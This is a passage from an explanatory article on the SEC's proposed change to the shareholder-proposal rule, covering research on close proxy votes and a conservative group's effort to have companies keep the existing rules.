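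The comment period closed on November 20. By early December the SEC had not adopted the change, though it could hold a final vote before the 2027 season of annual meetings. The rule could therefore change after investors have filed proposals but before shareholders vote on them. SOC Investment Group has already filed proposals asking Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to disclose their return on AI spending, and the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace have refiled their proposal at Palantir. McRitchie wants the current rule to cover proposals already submitted and any change to wait until states have workable rules of their own.

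### Do proposals change anything?

The best evidence that proposals add value comes from close votes. *The Vote Is Cast* (2012), by Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe, compared governance proposals that barely won a majority with proposals that barely lost. The two groups of companies should be similar on average, so a difference in their share prices probably comes from the vote. Passing a proposal was associated with a gain of 1.3%, and each provision that a company then adopted added about 2.8%. At a company worth $10 billion, a 1.3% gain is $130 million, over three times the SEC's estimate of yearly savings for the whole market.

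McRitchie also cites an SEC staff study of proxy access, which lets large, long-term shareholders put their own director candidates on the company's ballot. Share prices at the companies concerned rose an extra 0.53% when investors announced proposals for proxy access. The practice then spread from six companies to about 800. This is good evidence that a campaign of proposals can change how companies run elections, even when each vote is only advisory.

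Other research is less favorable to shareholder proposals. In *Opportunistic Proposals by Union Shareholders* (2019), John Matsusaka, Oguzhan Ozbas and Irene Yi found that unions filed about a fifth more proposals in years when a company's labor contract was expiring, and about two-thirds more when negotiations were contentious, which suggests that unions used some proposals as bargaining chips. In *Can Shareholder Proposals Hurt Shareholders?* (2021), the same economists studied share prices around SEC decisions on excluding proposals and found signs that investors welcomed some of the exclusions. Matthew Denes, Jonathan Karpoff and Victoria McWilliams reviewed 73 studies in *Thirty Years of Shareholder Activism* (2017) and concluded that activists with large stakes tended to improve companies, while proposals usually had little effect.

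These findings can be reconciled, because some proposals raise a company's value, others serve the filer, and many do neither. The positive studies concern voting rules and takeover defences, where investors broadly agree on what they want. They provide little evidence about proposals for a report on military customers. None of the proposals on that subject at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft or Palantir won a majority, so researchers cannot compare narrow wins with narrow losses. Share-price studies also do not measure what some filers care about most. A religious order that asks how an army uses a cloud service wants to prevent harm, and success might leave the share price unchanged or lower it.

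Evidence that the average proposal achieves little is not enough to justify rescinding the rule. Shareholders already reject most weak proposals, and the resubmission thresholds keep unpopular ones from returning every year. Rescission would also remove popular proposals, such as the equal-voting proposal at Alphabet, which won at least four-fifths of outside votes.

### A conservative group's workaround

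If companies may set their own rules, shareholders can ask them to keep the old ones. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), the conservative group behind Alphabet's most popular AI proposal, began doing this before the SEC published its plan. It filed a proposal asking Procter & Gamble to preserve shareholders' access to the ballot, ahead of a May 1 deadline. The company scheduled a vote for October 13. NLPC filed similar proposals at Microsoft and Oracle, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026).

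Microsoft settled by agreeing to preserve these rights through 2027, while Oracle put the proposal on its ballot. Microsoft avoided a vote it might well have lost, and it gave up little because its shareholders have rejected the recent proposals about military customers and AI. If the SEC withdraws the rule soon, the agreement gives some protection to investors pressing Microsoft over its dealings with Israel's military. After 2027, Microsoft could stop accepting proposals unless investors get an extension or its home state, Washington, requires it to continue.

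The method depends on the rule it is meant to replace, because NLPC needed Rule 14a-8 to get its proposal considered. Once the rule is gone, investors at companies that have made no such promise will have less leverage. The method would not work at SpaceX unless the filers together held 3% of the shares.

NLPC's campaign also cuts across party lines. A Republican-led SEC wants to end the rule, and prominent Democrats have criticized SpaceX's limits on shareholders, but NLPC uses the rule to challenge companies from the right. On this issue, it is on the same side as the Catholic orders and labor-linked investors whose other proposals it would often oppose.
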